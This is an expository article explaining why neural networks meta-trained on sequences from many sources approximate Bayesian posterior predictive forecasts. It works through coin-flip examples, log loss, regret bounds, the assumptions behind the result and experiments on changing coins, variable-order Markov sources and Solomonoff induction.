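# Meta-trained sequence predictors as approximate Bayesian posterior predictives

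## Sequence prediction, log loss and training on many sources

A sequence predictor reads a sequence one item at a time and, before each item arrives, assigns a probability to every value the item could take. Language models are sequence predictors whose items are tokens (words or pieces of words), and their task is called next-token prediction. A meta-trained predictor is a neural network trained at this task on sequences from many different sources, where a source is one process that generates sequences, such as a coin with a fixed bias. The input doesn't identify the source, so the network can predict well only by using the earlier items as evidence about it. With enough training and a large enough network, its predictions should come close to an average of the sources' own predictions, weighted by how probable each source is given the items so far. Statisticians can write this average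 as an explicit formula, and all of its terms can be defined using coin flips, where heads and tails are the only two tokens.

### Guessing which coin

Suppose someone has two coins, one that lands heads 80% of the time and one that lands heads 20% of the time. They pick one at random and flip it repeatedly without revealing which it is, and the predictor has to state a probability of heads before each flip. Each coin is a source, and drawing a source at random and then a sequence from it defines a distribution over sequences called the training mixture.

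The prior is the probability of each source before any flip, here one half for each coin. The posterior is the probability of each source once the flips so far, the context, have been taken into account. Bayes' rule multiplies each source's prior by the probability that source assigns to the context, then rescales so that the results sum to one. With $s$ for the source and $x$ for the context:

$$P(s \mid x) = \frac{P(s)\,P(x \mid s)}{\sum_{s'} P(s')\,P(x \mid s')}$$

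After a single head, the products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for the heads-heavy coin and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for the other, so the heads-heavy coin now has a posterior probability of 80%. The probability that the next flip is heads is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. This average of the coins' predictions is the posterior predictive:

$$P(\text{next} \mid x) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid x)\,P(\text{next} \mid s, x)$$

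The exact Bayesian predictor outputs this average at every step.

The best predictions for the same flips depend on the mixture. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained networks on the two-coin mixture and, separately, on coins whose bias is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Under that uniform prior, averaging over all possible biases gives a probability of $(h+1)/(h+t+2)$ that the next flip is heads, after $h$ heads and $t$ tails.

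| Flips so far | Posterior of the 80% coin | Next flip heads, two-coin prior | Next flip heads, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| H | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| HH | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| HHT | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 8 heads, 2 tails | 0.9998 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

After eight heads and two tails, the two-coin predictor puts almost all its posterior weight on one coin. The uniform-prior predictor still gives weight to coins of bias 0.6 or 0.7, so it predicts heads with a lower probability.

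The last row leaves out the order of the flips because the order makes no difference. The counts of heads and tails are a sufficient statistic, meaning a summary of the context that keeps everything relevant to prediction. For the two-coin mixture, the difference between the counts is enough, so HHT and a single H give the same posterior, though they give different posteriors under the uniform prior. How much a predictor has to store therefore depends on the mixture as well as the sequence.

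A sequence is exchangeable when its probability does not depend on the order of its observations. Under the two-coin mixture, HHT, HTH and THH each have probability 0.08. The flips are not independent, because an early head makes a later head more likely. Two heads in a row have probability 0.34, compared with 0.25 for independent fair flips. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence of heads and tails is a mixture of coins. Markov chains are generally not exchangeable. Each symbol depends on the one before it, so a predictor has to count transitions between symbols, not just the symbols.

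### Scoring predictions in bits

Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the token that occurred, summed over the sequence. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits. For a single coin flip, a forecast of 50% heads gives a loss of one bit whether the coin lands heads or tails. A forecast of 80% heads gives a loss of 0.32 bits if the coin lands heads and 2.32 bits if it lands tails. A predictor that might be wrong should avoid a forecast of 100% heads, because the loss is infinite if the coin lands tails.

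In their survey *Universal Prediction*, Merhav and Feder (1998) give several reasons for scoring this way. Logarithms turn the product of step-by-step probabilities into a sum, which is convenient. More important, the log loss of a sequence is its ideal code length, so a compression program using the predictor's probabilities can store the sequence in about that many bits. And if the data come from some source, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is the source's true probability. On HHT, the exact Bayesian predictor for the two-coin mixture incurs losses of 1, 0.56 and 2.09 bits, about 3.6 in all. THH has the same total, split differently across the three steps.

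Even a perfect forecast has a cost. Someone who knows that the coin lands heads 80% of the time still loses 0.72 bits per flip on average, while someone who always answers 50% loses one bit. The difference of 0.28 bits is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the coin's true distribution $P$ and the forecast $Q$:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{x} P(x)\,\log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. It is not symmetric, and the distribution that generates the data comes first.

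Regret is a predictor's expected extra log loss compared with a predictor that has the true source built in. For the exact Bayesian predictor on the two-coin mixture, regret is 0.28 bits on the first flip and 0.18 on the second, and it shrinks towards zero as the flips identify the coin. The gap to Bayes is a trained network's expected extra log loss compared with the exact Bayesian predictor. More training or a larger network can close this gap, but neither can remove the Bayesian predictor's own regret, which arises because that predictor isn't given the source.

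A good prior lowers log loss, though not by much for coins. On sequences from coins of bias 0.2 or 0.8, Feder and Urbanke found that the Bayesian predictor with the two-coin prior lost 2.29 bits less over 256 predictions than the one with the uniform prior. Both predictors converge on the right bias, but the two-coin predictor needs fewer flips.

### The meta-training loop

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, set out the training procedure in four steps.

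1. Reset the memory. The network's internal state, or its context, goes back to the same fixed starting value.
2. Draw a source from the prior, for instance a coin with a random bias. The network does not receive the bias.
3. Draw a sequence from that source. The network predicts each token from the ones before it.
4. Take a gradient step, a small change to the weights in the direction that lowers the log loss on the sequence.

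The loop then repeats with a new source. In their coin experiments, Genewein and colleagues trained the predictor for 1,000 gradient steps, each on a batch of 256 sequences of 100 flips.

Without the reset, the state left over from the last coin would affect the forecasts for the next one. Drawing new sources limits what the weights can usefully store. If every sequence came from the 80% coin, the best network would always predict 0.8, regardless of the flips. In *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, an early demonstration of the method, Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001) distinguished ordinary learning from meta-learning by the training data, which come from a single function in ordinary learning and from many functions in meta-learning.

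Bayes' rule appears nowhere in the four steps. It enters through the data, a point that Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, put at the centre of their account. Take 10,000 training sequences from the two-coin mixture. About 800 of them begin HHT. Of those 800, about 640 come from the heads-heavy coin and 160 from the other, which is the posterior of 80% in the table. The next flip is heads in about 544 of the 800 cases, or 68%. A network that simply fits how often heads follows HHT will arrive at 0.68, and so at the posterior predictive, without any representation of coins in the training procedure. Ortega and colleagues describe this as turning a problem of probabilistic inference into one of curve fitting. (That the fit with the lowest expected loss is exactly the Bayesian predictor takes a short proof, which comes next.)

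### Adapting while the weights stay fixed

After training, the network's weights stop changing, but its forecast should still climb from 0.5 towards 0.8 over a run of heads. A short computer program with two counters can do the same thing without changing its code, by updating the counters and computing its forecast from them.

Ortega and colleagues write a recurrent network, one that carries an internal state from token to token, in just this form. At each step a fixed function $f$ takes the latest token $x_{t-1}$ and the old memory $m_{t-1}$ and returns a forecast $\pi_t$ and a new memory $m_t$:

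$$(\pi_t, m_t) = f(x_{t-1}, m_{t-1})$$

Training sets the weights, which determine $f$. For coins with a uniform prior, the smallest machine that predicts perfectly has one memory state for each pair of head and tail counts. Each flip adds one to the matching count, so HT and TH lead to the same state. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, instead uses the context as its memory, since the earlier tokens are available at every step.

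A predictor without memory cannot adapt, whatever its weights. Its forecast for the fifth flip would have to be the same after four heads as after four tails. On the two-coin mixture, the best such forecast is 0.5 every time, which incurs 0.28 extra bits of loss per flip for as long as the sequence lasts.

Younger and colleagues showed the effect with functions instead of coins. They trained recurrent networks on the sixteen possible true-or-false functions of two true-or-false inputs, presenting 256 examples of one function before switching to another. The design that worked was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which has cells for holding information over long stretches. The trained network's error jumped each time a new function began, and the network then learned the function from about ten examples. They measured squared error rather than the log loss used in later work. As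 in that work, the weights held a learning procedure, and changing signals in the network held what it had learned about the current function.

Researchers now call this kind of improvement, in which predictions get better as the model reads more of a sequence with its weights fixed, in-context learning. They also use the term amortized inference, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains as learning a computationally demanding inference rule once, during training, and reusing it afterwards. The trained network maps flips directly to probabilities, so it does not have to sum over coins before each forecast.

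### A posterior over sources, not over weights

The word "posterior" has another meaning in Bayesian deep learning. As *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) describes it, the posterior is a distribution over a network's weights given the training dataset, and a prediction is an average over the outputs that different weight settings would produce. This posterior represents uncertainty about which network is the right one.

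Meta-training yields one network with one setting of its weights. Its uncertainty is about the source of the current sequence. This uncertainty changes with every token of context and appears only in the forecasts, such as the forecast of 0.68 after a single head. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) make the same distinction in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*. They claim a posterior predictive over hidden task variables, as a statement about the function from inputs to outputs, and make no claim about uncertainty over weights. Having one kind of posterior does not imply having the other. For example, averaging over a thousand weight settings of a network without memory would still give a predictor that ignores the context.

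*Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) contrasts the traditional view of training as a search for the best-fitting parameters with a view of it as approximating a posterior. Both views apply to meta-trained predictors, because gradient descent fits a single set of parameters and the function those parameters compute approximates the posterior predictive over sources. A match in forecasts does not show how the network produces them, and Feder and Urbanke caution that agreement in loss does not establish that a network computes a posterior at all.

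### Where the idea comes from

The oldest work comes from information theory. Merhav and Feder trace it from Claude Shannon, who used prediction to estimate the entropy of English, to Davisson, Rissanen and others, who worked on universal coding. Universal coding seeks one compression scheme that does nearly as well on every source in a family as a scheme designed for that source alone. Rissanen's *Universal Coding, Information, Prediction, and Estimation* (1984) connected such codes to the statistical problems of prediction and estimation. Information theorists call the excess code length redundancy, which is the same quantity as regret, and *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) applies the definition to language models. In a separate line of neural network research, Cotter and Conwell argued in 1990 that networks with fixed weights can learn, and Younger and colleagues used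 gradient descent to find such networks automatically. A 2019 report by Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind linked the two lines of work by showing that memory-based meta-learning with log loss approximates the Bayesian mixture long familiar from universal prediction.

The account is relevant to language models because their training text comes from many authors, topics and tasks, usually without labels identifying them. Genewein and colleagues therefore describe the most advanced models as implicitly meta-trained on an unknown mixture of sources. Nobody can write that mixture down, so tests on language models have to check for consistency with Bayes' rule instead of comparing forecasts with the exact answer, as tests on coins can.

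## Why the best predictor on a mixture of sources is a Bayesian one

A network trained on the two-coin mixture that learns how often heads follows HHT gives heads a probability of 0.68, which is the posterior predictive probability. More generally, for every training mixture and every context, the predictor with the lowest expected log loss is the exact Bayesian predictor. Ortega and colleagues stated this result for networks with memory, building on older facts from information theory. The proof first shows that the best predictor reproduces the probabilities of the training mixture, then that reproducing them amounts to applying Bayes' rule.

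### The lowest possible loss

Write $x_{1:n}$ for a sequence of $n$ tokens and $x_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. The training mixture gives each sequence the average of the probabilities that the sources give it:

$$P(x_{1:n}) = \int P(x_{1:n} \mid s)\,P(s)\,ds$$

With a finite number of sources, the integral is a sum. For two flips of the two-coin mixture, HH has probability 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.34. TT has the same probability, and HT and TH each have probability 0.16.

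A predictor $Q$ outputs one forecast at a time. By the chain rule of probability, its forecasts multiply to a probability for the whole sequence:

$$Q(x_{1:n}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} Q(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Its log loss on the sequence is therefore $-\log_2 Q(x_{1:n})$. Averaging over sources, and then over the sequences from each source, gives the expected loss:

$$-\int P(s) \sum_{x} P(x \mid s)\,\log_2 Q(x)\,ds = -\sum_{x} P(x)\,\log_2 Q(x)$$

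The source drops out in this step because $Q$ can't observe it. $Q$ gives HH the same probability whichever coin produced it, so only the total probability of HH across coins matters. Training doesn't require calculating the integral, because drawing a new source for each sequence averages over the sources.

Adding and subtracting $\sum_x P(x) \log_2 P(x)$ splits the expected loss in two:

$$-\sum_x P(x)\log_2 Q(x) = \underbrace{-\sum_x P(x)\log_2 P(x)}_{\text{entropy of the mixture}} + \underbrace{\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}}_{D(P\,\|\,Q)}$$

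The entropy depends only on the mixture, so training can lower only the KL divergence. That the divergence cannot be negative follows from the inequality $\ln z \le z - 1$, in which the two sides are equal only at $z = 1$. Setting $z = Q(x)/P(x)$ and averaging over the sequences that the mixture can produce gives

$$\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)} \;\le\; \sum_x \bigl(Q(x) - P(x)\bigr) \;\le\; 0$$

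The left side is the negative of the divergence, measured in nats. It is zero only if $Q(x) = P(x)$ for every sequence $x$ that the mixture can produce. The lowest expected loss is therefore the entropy of the mixture, and only a predictor that matches the mixture achieves it.

Here are four predictors on two flips from the two-coin mixture:

| Predictor | Probability of HH | Probability of HT | Expected loss (bits) | Excess (bits) |
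|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian, two-coin prior | 0.34 | 0.16 | 1.904 | 0 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.33 | 0.17 | 1.905 | 0.0006 |
| Trusts the likelier coin | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.962 | 0.058 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.000 | 0.096 |

The third predictor forecasts an 80% chance of heads after one head, as if the coin were known. But one time in five the head came from the other coin, so it is better to average over both coins, which gives 68%. The uniform-prior predictor has the wrong prior, but its loss here is almost as low as possible because it forecasts 67% after a head. Predictors with different priors can therefore have nearly the same loss.

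The divergence also splits by position:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}}\Bigl[D\bigl(P(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\,\|\,Q(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\bigr)\Bigr]$$

None of the terms can be negative, so the best predictor must match the mixture at every position and in every context that can occur. A good forecast late in the sequence can't make up for a poor one earlier. Each term of the sum is the gap to Bayes at one position. Feder and Urbanke point out that this gap measures the remaining excess training loss without source labels.

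*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) gives a parallel proof for supervised learning, where the context is a small dataset of inputs and outputs and the network predicts the output for one more input. The only requirement on the prior is that a program can draw datasets from it.

### Where Bayes' rule comes in

The best forecast is now the mixture's own conditional probability, which is the probability of the longer sequence divided by that of the shorter one. Writing out the mixture in the numerator gives

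$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{P(x_{1:t})}{P(x_{<t})} = \int \frac{P(s)\,P(x_{<t} \mid s)}{P(x_{<t})}\,P(x_t \mid s, x_{<t})\,ds$$

The fraction inside the integral is Bayes' rule for $P(s \mid x_{<t})$. The best forecast is therefore the average of the sources' forecasts with posterior weights, which is the posterior predictive. Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, writes the weights in a form that updates with each token:

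$$P(s \mid x_{1:t}) = P(s \mid x_{<t}) \times \frac{P(x_t \mid s, x_{<t})}{P(x_t \mid x_{<t})}$$

A source gains weight when it gave the new token a higher probability than the average forecast did, and loses weight when it gave a lower one.

Both forms give the same numbers for the two coins. The mixture gives H, HH and HHH probabilities of 0.5, 0.34 and 0.26, so the forecast of heads is 0.5 at first, 0.34/0.5 = 0.68 after one head, and 0.26/0.34 = 0.765 after two. In the form that uses weights, the weight on the heads-heavy coin rises from 0.8 after one head to 0.8 × 0.8/0.68 = 0.941 after two, and the forecast is then 0.941 × 0.8 + 0.059 × 0.2 = 0.765.

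Under the uniform prior, a run of $h$ heads has probability $\int_0^1 \theta^h\,d\theta = 1/(h+1)$, where $\theta$ is the coin's bias. Runs of one, two and three heads therefore have probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the forecast for heads is 1/2 on the first flip, 2/3 after one head and 3/4 after two. The two predictors start close together, but after ten heads the uniform-prior forecast is 11/12, or about 0.92, while the two-coin forecast has levelled off at 0.80 because that mixture contains no coin with a higher bias.

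The Bayesian predictor is best on average over the mixture, but not necessarily on each source. A program that always forecasts 0.8 does better on the heads-heavy coin, but on the other coin it loses 1.2 bits per flip more than necessary. Hutter proves that no predictor can do at least as well as the Bayesian one on every source and strictly better on one of them. For log loss and a prior that gives every source some weight, this follows from the result above, since such a predictor would have a lower average loss.

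### The cost of not knowing the source

Even the exact Bayesian predictor has to find out which source it faces. The mixture probability of a sequence is a sum, and one of its terms belongs to the true source $s$. All the terms are non-negative, so $P(x) \ge P(s)\,P(x \mid s)$. Taking logarithms gives

$$-\log_2 P(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 P(x \mid s) + \log_2\frac{1}{P(s)}$$

With $M$ equally likely sources, the last term is $\log_2 M$. The Bayesian predictor therefore loses at most $\log_2 M$ bits more than a predictor that has the true source built in. This limit applies to the total extra loss over a sequence of any length, and it holds for each individual sequence as well as on average. The limit is one bit for two coins and only about ten bits for a thousand equally likely sources.

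Bayes' rule also gives the Bayesian predictor's exact extra loss on a particular sequence, which is $\log_2 \frac{P(s \mid x)}{P(s)}$. This is measured relative to a predictor that knows the source. The extra loss grows as the posterior of the true source rises, and it stops growing once the posterior is close to one. It can be negative if the data are misleading. For example, when the heads-heavy coin lands TT, the Bayesian predictor's loss is about 3.1 bits lower than that of a predictor that knows the coin.

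Feder and Urbanke constructed a case with far more possibilities. Each of 16 symbols stands for a pair of hidden values, and the two values follow separate Markov chains. The table that matches pairs to symbols changes from one sequence to the next. There are 259,459,200 tables that differ in effect, and the logarithm of that number is 27.95 bits. Over 1,024 predictions, the Bayesian predictor without the table had a total loss 27.50 bits higher than the one with it. By the end it had almost identified the table, and its extra loss averaged less than 0.03 bits per prediction.

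A continuous range of sources needs a different argument. Under the uniform prior, any exact value of the bias has prior probability zero, so $\log_2 1/P(s)$ is infinite and the bound is useless. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes how to fix this by comparing the mixture with all the sources in a small neighbourhood of the true one. The total excess log loss then grows without limit, but only logarithmically with the sequence length.

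For coins the cost has a simple formula. The uniform-prior mixture makes every number of heads from 0 to $n$ equally likely, so identifying that number costs $\log_2(n+1)$ bits. A predictor that knows the bias $\theta$ already expects about $\theta n$ heads. For this predictor, the number of heads is worth only the entropy of the binomial distribution, which is close to $\tfrac12 \log_2(2\pi e\,n\,\theta(1-\theta))$. All orders of the flips with the same number of heads are equally likely for both predictors, so the order adds nothing to the difference. What remains is

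$$\log_2(n+1) - \tfrac12\log_2\bigl(2\pi e\,n\,\theta(1-\theta)\bigr) \;\approx\; \tfrac12\log_2 n - \tfrac12\log_2\bigl(2\pi e\,\theta(1-\theta)\bigr)$$

The second term does not depend on $n$, so the number of extra bits grows as $\tfrac12\log_2 n$. Hutter explains the factor of $\tfrac12$ by noting that after $n$ flips, the data determine the bias only to an accuracy of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The interval from 0 to 1 therefore contains roughly $\sqrt{n}$ distinguishable values, and choosing one of them takes $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ bits.

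| Flips of a coin with bias 0.2 | Total cost, two-coin prior (bits) | Total cost, uniform prior (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 1.12 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 2.61 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 4.26 |

These formulas account for the 2.29 bits that the two-coin prior saved in Feder and Urbanke's coin experiment. At that experiment's sequence length, the uniform prior adds 3.28 bits to the loss and the two-coin prior adds 1.00, a difference of 2.28.

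With $k$ unknown parameters instead of one, the extra log loss from not knowing them is about $\tfrac{k}{2}\log_2 n$ bits once the sequence is long enough. A general Markov chain on 64 symbols has 64 × 63 = 4,032 free parameters, while a pair of independent chains on 8 symbols each has only 112. A predictor that ignores the pairing has to estimate all 4,032 from the same tokens, which increases its log loss, so training on such data favours a network that uses the structure.

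The bound on the extra loss also limits how often the Bayesian forecast can be far off. Hutter extends a 1978 result by Ray Solomonoff from binary sequences to any finite alphabet, showing that the expected sum of the squared forecast errors is at most $\ln 1/P(s)$. For the two coins, fewer than 35 forecasts in an infinite sequence are expected to miss the true bias by more than 0.1.

### Squared error and accuracy

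Log loss is one of several possible losses, and the choice determines how much of the posterior predictive the network has to produce. Suppose the network outputs a number $a$ and the loss is $(y - a)^2$, where $y$ is the value that arrives. For a given context $x$, the expected loss is the variance of $y$ plus $(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x] - a)^2$. The best output is therefore the mean of the posterior predictive, and the rest of the distribution has no effect on it. If one source always produces −1 and an equally likely one always produces +1, the best first output is 0, which neither source ever produces. The best output would also be 0 if the only source always produced 0.

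For tokens coded as 0 and 1, the mean is the probability of a 1, which determines the full distribution. So the squared error that Younger and colleagues used for true-or-false outputs has the same ideal solution as log loss. With more than two tokens, squared error recovers the full distribution if the network outputs one number per token and the target is 1 for the token that occurred and 0 for the others. For continuous outcomes, Müller and colleagues divided the range into buckets that are equally likely under the prior and trained the network to predict the bucket under log loss. The network's output then approximates both the mean and the shape of the distribution.

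Maximizing accuracy, the share of correct guesses, requires even less. *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026), a study of networks that predict grids of cells changing by a hidden rule, gives an example with two outcomes of probability 0.9 and 0.1. Always guessing the likelier outcome is right 90% of the time, while guessing at random with those probabilities is right only 82% of the time. A network trained purely for accuracy only needs to identify the most probable outcome, and could get the probabilities badly wrong without any penalty.

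### The assumptions

The proof compares all possible predictors under the exact expected loss, whereas training moves in small steps among the functions that one network can compute and uses a finite number of sequences. Ortega and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that training finds the minimizer.

Realizability is the condition that some setting of the weights reproduces the exact Bayesian predictor. Without it, the network can at best learn whichever forecast it can compute that has the smallest divergence from the mixture, and this need not be Bayesian for any prior over coins. For example, if a network can remember only the last flip, its best forecast on the two-coin mixture is a 0.68 probability of heads after a head and 0.32 after a tail. It loses about 0.18 bits per flip more than a predictor that knows the coin, however long the sequence. Experiments are needed to determine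 which limits real architectures impose. Ortega and colleagues also use "realizable" to mean that the true source is one of those in the mixture. Test sequences drawn from the training mixture automatically satisfy this second condition.

Gradient descent may stop before finding suitable weights, even if they exist. The result then weakens gradually, because the excess loss still equals the divergence from the Bayesian forecasts. By an inequality that Hutter also uses, an average excess of 0.001 bits per coin flip means that the forecasts differ from the Bayesian ones by at most about 0.019 in root mean square. But this bound is an average over contexts. A context that appears in one of every 10,000 training sequences contributes very little to the loss, so a network can forecast poorly there even when its overall loss is nearly optimal.

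The third assumption is that training minimizes the expected loss over every sequence the mixture could produce, but a training set contains only some of them. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning Universal Predictors* that the loss on a fixed training set is instead minimized by the empirical distribution, if the network can represent it. This distribution gives each training sequence a probability equal to its observed frequency and gives every other sequence zero. The coin experiments of Genewein and colleagues used 256,000 sequences of 100 flips. After seeing forty flips of a training sequence, a predictor that matched the empirical distribution would usually be certain of the next flip, because only one training sequence would still fit. On a new sequence, it would soon give zero probability to a flip that then occurred, and its loss would be infinite.

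As the number of training sequences grows, the empirical distribution converges to the mixture, so the problem disappears in the limit. Drawing fresh sequences at every gradient step also helps, because each step then follows an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected loss and the network has no fixed set to memorize. New sequences do not help if they all come from the same few sources. The training mixture then covers only those sources, and by the theorem, the best predictor is the Bayesian one for them rather than for the wider range the developer may have intended.

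The theorem covers only contexts that have positive probability in training. The divergence weights each context by how often it occurs, so a context that never occurs has no effect on the loss. Suppose a mixture contains two coins, one that always lands heads and one that always lands tails. After HT, both sources have likelihood zero, and Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero. Training doesn't constrain the forecast after HT, so the network's output there depends on how it generalizes. Müller and colleagues therefore limit their result to inputs for which the conditional distribution is defined. Training also doesn't constrain forecasts for sequences longer than those in training. If a network is trained on sequences of 100 coin flips, its forecast of the 150th flip never affects the loss, although the Bayesian formula for that flip is well defined.

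### One forecast, many algorithms

The theorem fixes the function from contexts to forecasts and leaves open how a network computes it. For the two-coin mixture, a program could store a weight for each coin and multiply both weights by the likelihood of each flip. Another could store only the difference $d$ between the numbers of heads and tails, and output

$$0.2 + \frac{0.6}{1 + 4^{-d}}$$

which is 0.68 for $d = 1$. A third could look up the answer in an enormous table of all contexts. Their losses are identical on every sequence, so log loss cannot favour one over another. Ortega and colleagues add that the training objective does not favour the smallest possible memory either, and that runs from different random starting weights can end with different internal machinery.

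The best predictor can be Bayesian even when the data do not come from hidden sources. In Pólya's urn, someone starts with one ball marked heads and one marked tails, draws a ball at random, and puts it back together with another ball of the same kind. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the chance that the next draw is heads is $(h+1)/(h+t+2)$, exactly as for coins with a uniformly distributed bias. The two procedures produce the same distribution over sequences, so they have the same best predictor. A network trained on the urn would therefore match a posterior predictive over coin biases, even though the urn procedure does not involve drawing a bias.

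The theorem does put one constraint on the network's internal computation. Suppose we add a fair coin to the two biased ones and make all three equally likely. The best forecast of heads is 50% both before any flips and after HT. If the next flip is heads, the best forecast rises to 62% in the first case but only to 60% in the second, because HT has made the fair coin more likely. A network that predicts optimally must therefore keep information that distinguishes the two situations, even while its forecasts are the same. It could store a posterior or a pair of counts, or it could look back at the flips themselves.

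## How closely trained networks match the exact Bayesian predictor

The optimality theorem describes a perfectly trained network, and real networks fall somewhat short of that ideal. Researchers estimate the shortfall using sources for which they can compute the exact Bayesian forecast. They score the network's forecast and the Bayesian one on the same sequences and take the difference in average log loss.

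Coins with a fixed bias are the easiest case. Feder and Urbanke trained one small transformer (two layers, about 117,000 weights) on coins of bias 0.2 or 0.8, and another of the same size on coins with a uniformly distributed bias. On new sequences from its own mixture, each network's total loss over 256 predictions was within 0.002 bits of the exact predictor's. On coins of bias 0.2 or 0.8, the network trained on the two-coin mixture lost 2.293 bits less than the network trained on uniformly distributed biases. The exact predictor loses 2.290 bits less on these coins with the two-coin prior than with the uniform prior. Each figure has a standard error of 0.015 bits, so the network had gained the full benefit of the right prior from its training data.

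### Coins that change bias without warning

A harder source changes its bias partway through a sequence, without any signal. After a run of surprising flips, the predictor has to weigh two explanations: chance, or a new coin. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, tested networks on such sequences. (Mikulik and colleagues had made a similar comparison in 2020, but they reset the network's memory whenever the source changed.)

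Each segment of a sequence has its own bias, drawn from a prior that favours values near 0 and 1. Within one segment, the exact forecast of heads after $h$ heads and $t$ tails is

$$\frac{h + \tfrac12}{h + t + 1}$$

A predictor that knew when the coin changed could reset its counts at each change. Genewein and colleagues call this predictor the KT Oracle and used it as a reference for the lowest regret one could hope for. Without that knowledge, the exact predictor must average over all the places a change could have happened. Nobody has an efficient way to compute this average for most rules about when changes occur, but there is one for two rules.

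The first algorithm, partition tree weighting (PTW), assumes that a sequence changes at its midpoint with probability one half. If it does, each half changes at its own midpoint with probability one half, and so on. In a sequence of two flips, for example, the coin changes after the first flip with probability one half. If the first flip is heads, the probability of heads on the second is 75% if the coin stays the same and 50% if it changes, so the exact forecast is 62.5%. A sequence of 256 flips has four changes on average. The second algorithm, LIN, assumes that the chance of a change after $k$ flips of the same coin is $1/(2k)$. It averages over all $2^{255}$ ways of dividing 256 flips into segments, but its running time grows only with the square of the sequence length.

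Genewein and colleagues trained plain recurrent networks, LSTMs, versions of both with an added memory stack, and transformers. They trained each design from ten random starting points and tested it on 10,000 new sequences of 256 flips. On LIN data, every run of every design matched the exact algorithm almost perfectly. On PTW data, the best run of each design was close to optimal, except that the plain recurrent network had a slightly larger error. When the coin changed at regular intervals, the networks did as well as the KT Oracle. The interval was the same in every training sequence, so the networks could store it in their weights.

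They also trained networks on data with segment lengths drawn uniformly between 1 and 256, a rule for which they had no exact algorithm. These networks had lower regret than LIN, the best available substitute. A researcher who can sample from a mixture can therefore train a good predictor for it without deriving one, though in this case they had no exact predictor to compare it with and so could not measure how close it came to optimal.

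The networks also made the errors one would expect from their training mixture. When an LSTM trained on sequences of 256 flips was tested on 512 flips of a coin that never changed, most of its extra loss relative to PTW arose around flips 128 and 384. Flip 128 had been the most likely place for a change in its training data. On data with segments of random length, the PTW-trained networks that had matched PTW most closely tended to do worse than the others, because PTW's assumptions are wrong for that data.

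Every design had higher regret on sequences longer than those in training. LSTMs held up best on sequences of up to 4,096 flips, while the transformer began to predict poorly soon after flip 256. Part of the increase in regret comes from the test itself, because the most likely change points under PTW depend on the sequence length.

### Markov chains with variable memory, and random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues moved from coins to variable-order Markov sources, in which each bit depends on earlier bits and the number of earlier bits that matter varies. For example, a source might use one coin after a 0, but after a 1 use one of two other coins, depending on the bit before that. To generate a source, they started with a single coin and, with probability one half, replaced it with two coins, one for each value of the previous bit. They repeated this for every new coin, going one bit further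 back each time, up to 24 bits.

The exact predictor for this mixture is context tree weighting (CTW), which averages over all such trees. If it looks back at most one bit, it averages over two options, a single coin of unknown bias and a pair of such coins, one used after a 0 and the other after a 1. The two options are equally likely at the start. Suppose the sequence so far is 010101, and the bit before it is taken to be 0. The single coin gives this sequence a probability of 0.0049 and the pair gives it 0.0146, so the pair now has a posterior probability of 75%. The single coin predicts a 0 next with probability 50%. The pair predicts a 0 with probability 2.5/3, or 83%, because the coin used after a 1 has produced a 0 both times. The weighted average of these predictions gives a 75% probability that the next bit is 0.

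They trained five designs in three sizes, each on 64 million sequences of 256 bits. The largest transformer, with six layers, matched CTW, and the largest LSTM came close. Half of the randomly generated sources are single coins, and about 70% depend on at most the previous two bits, so a network with a short memory can do fairly well on average. The results for each tree depth are more informative, and there the smaller networks predicted well only for shallow trees. Contexts of eleven or more bits were too rare in the test data to measure reliably. On sequences of 1,024 bits, the transformers again failed soon after the training length, and the LSTMs did best.

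A computer program is a far more general kind of source. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is the Bayesian predictor whose sources are all possible programs. A program $p$ that is $\ell(p)$ bits long has prior weight $2^{-\ell(p)}$, so shorter programs count for more. The mixture probability of a sequence $x$ is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with $x$:

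$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p) = x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $U$ is the computer that runs the programs, and the asterisk stands for any continuation. Each new symbol eliminates the programs that would have produced a different symbol. With this prior, Solomonoff's bound on the total squared error is $K \ln 2$ for a source whose shortest program is $K$ bits long.

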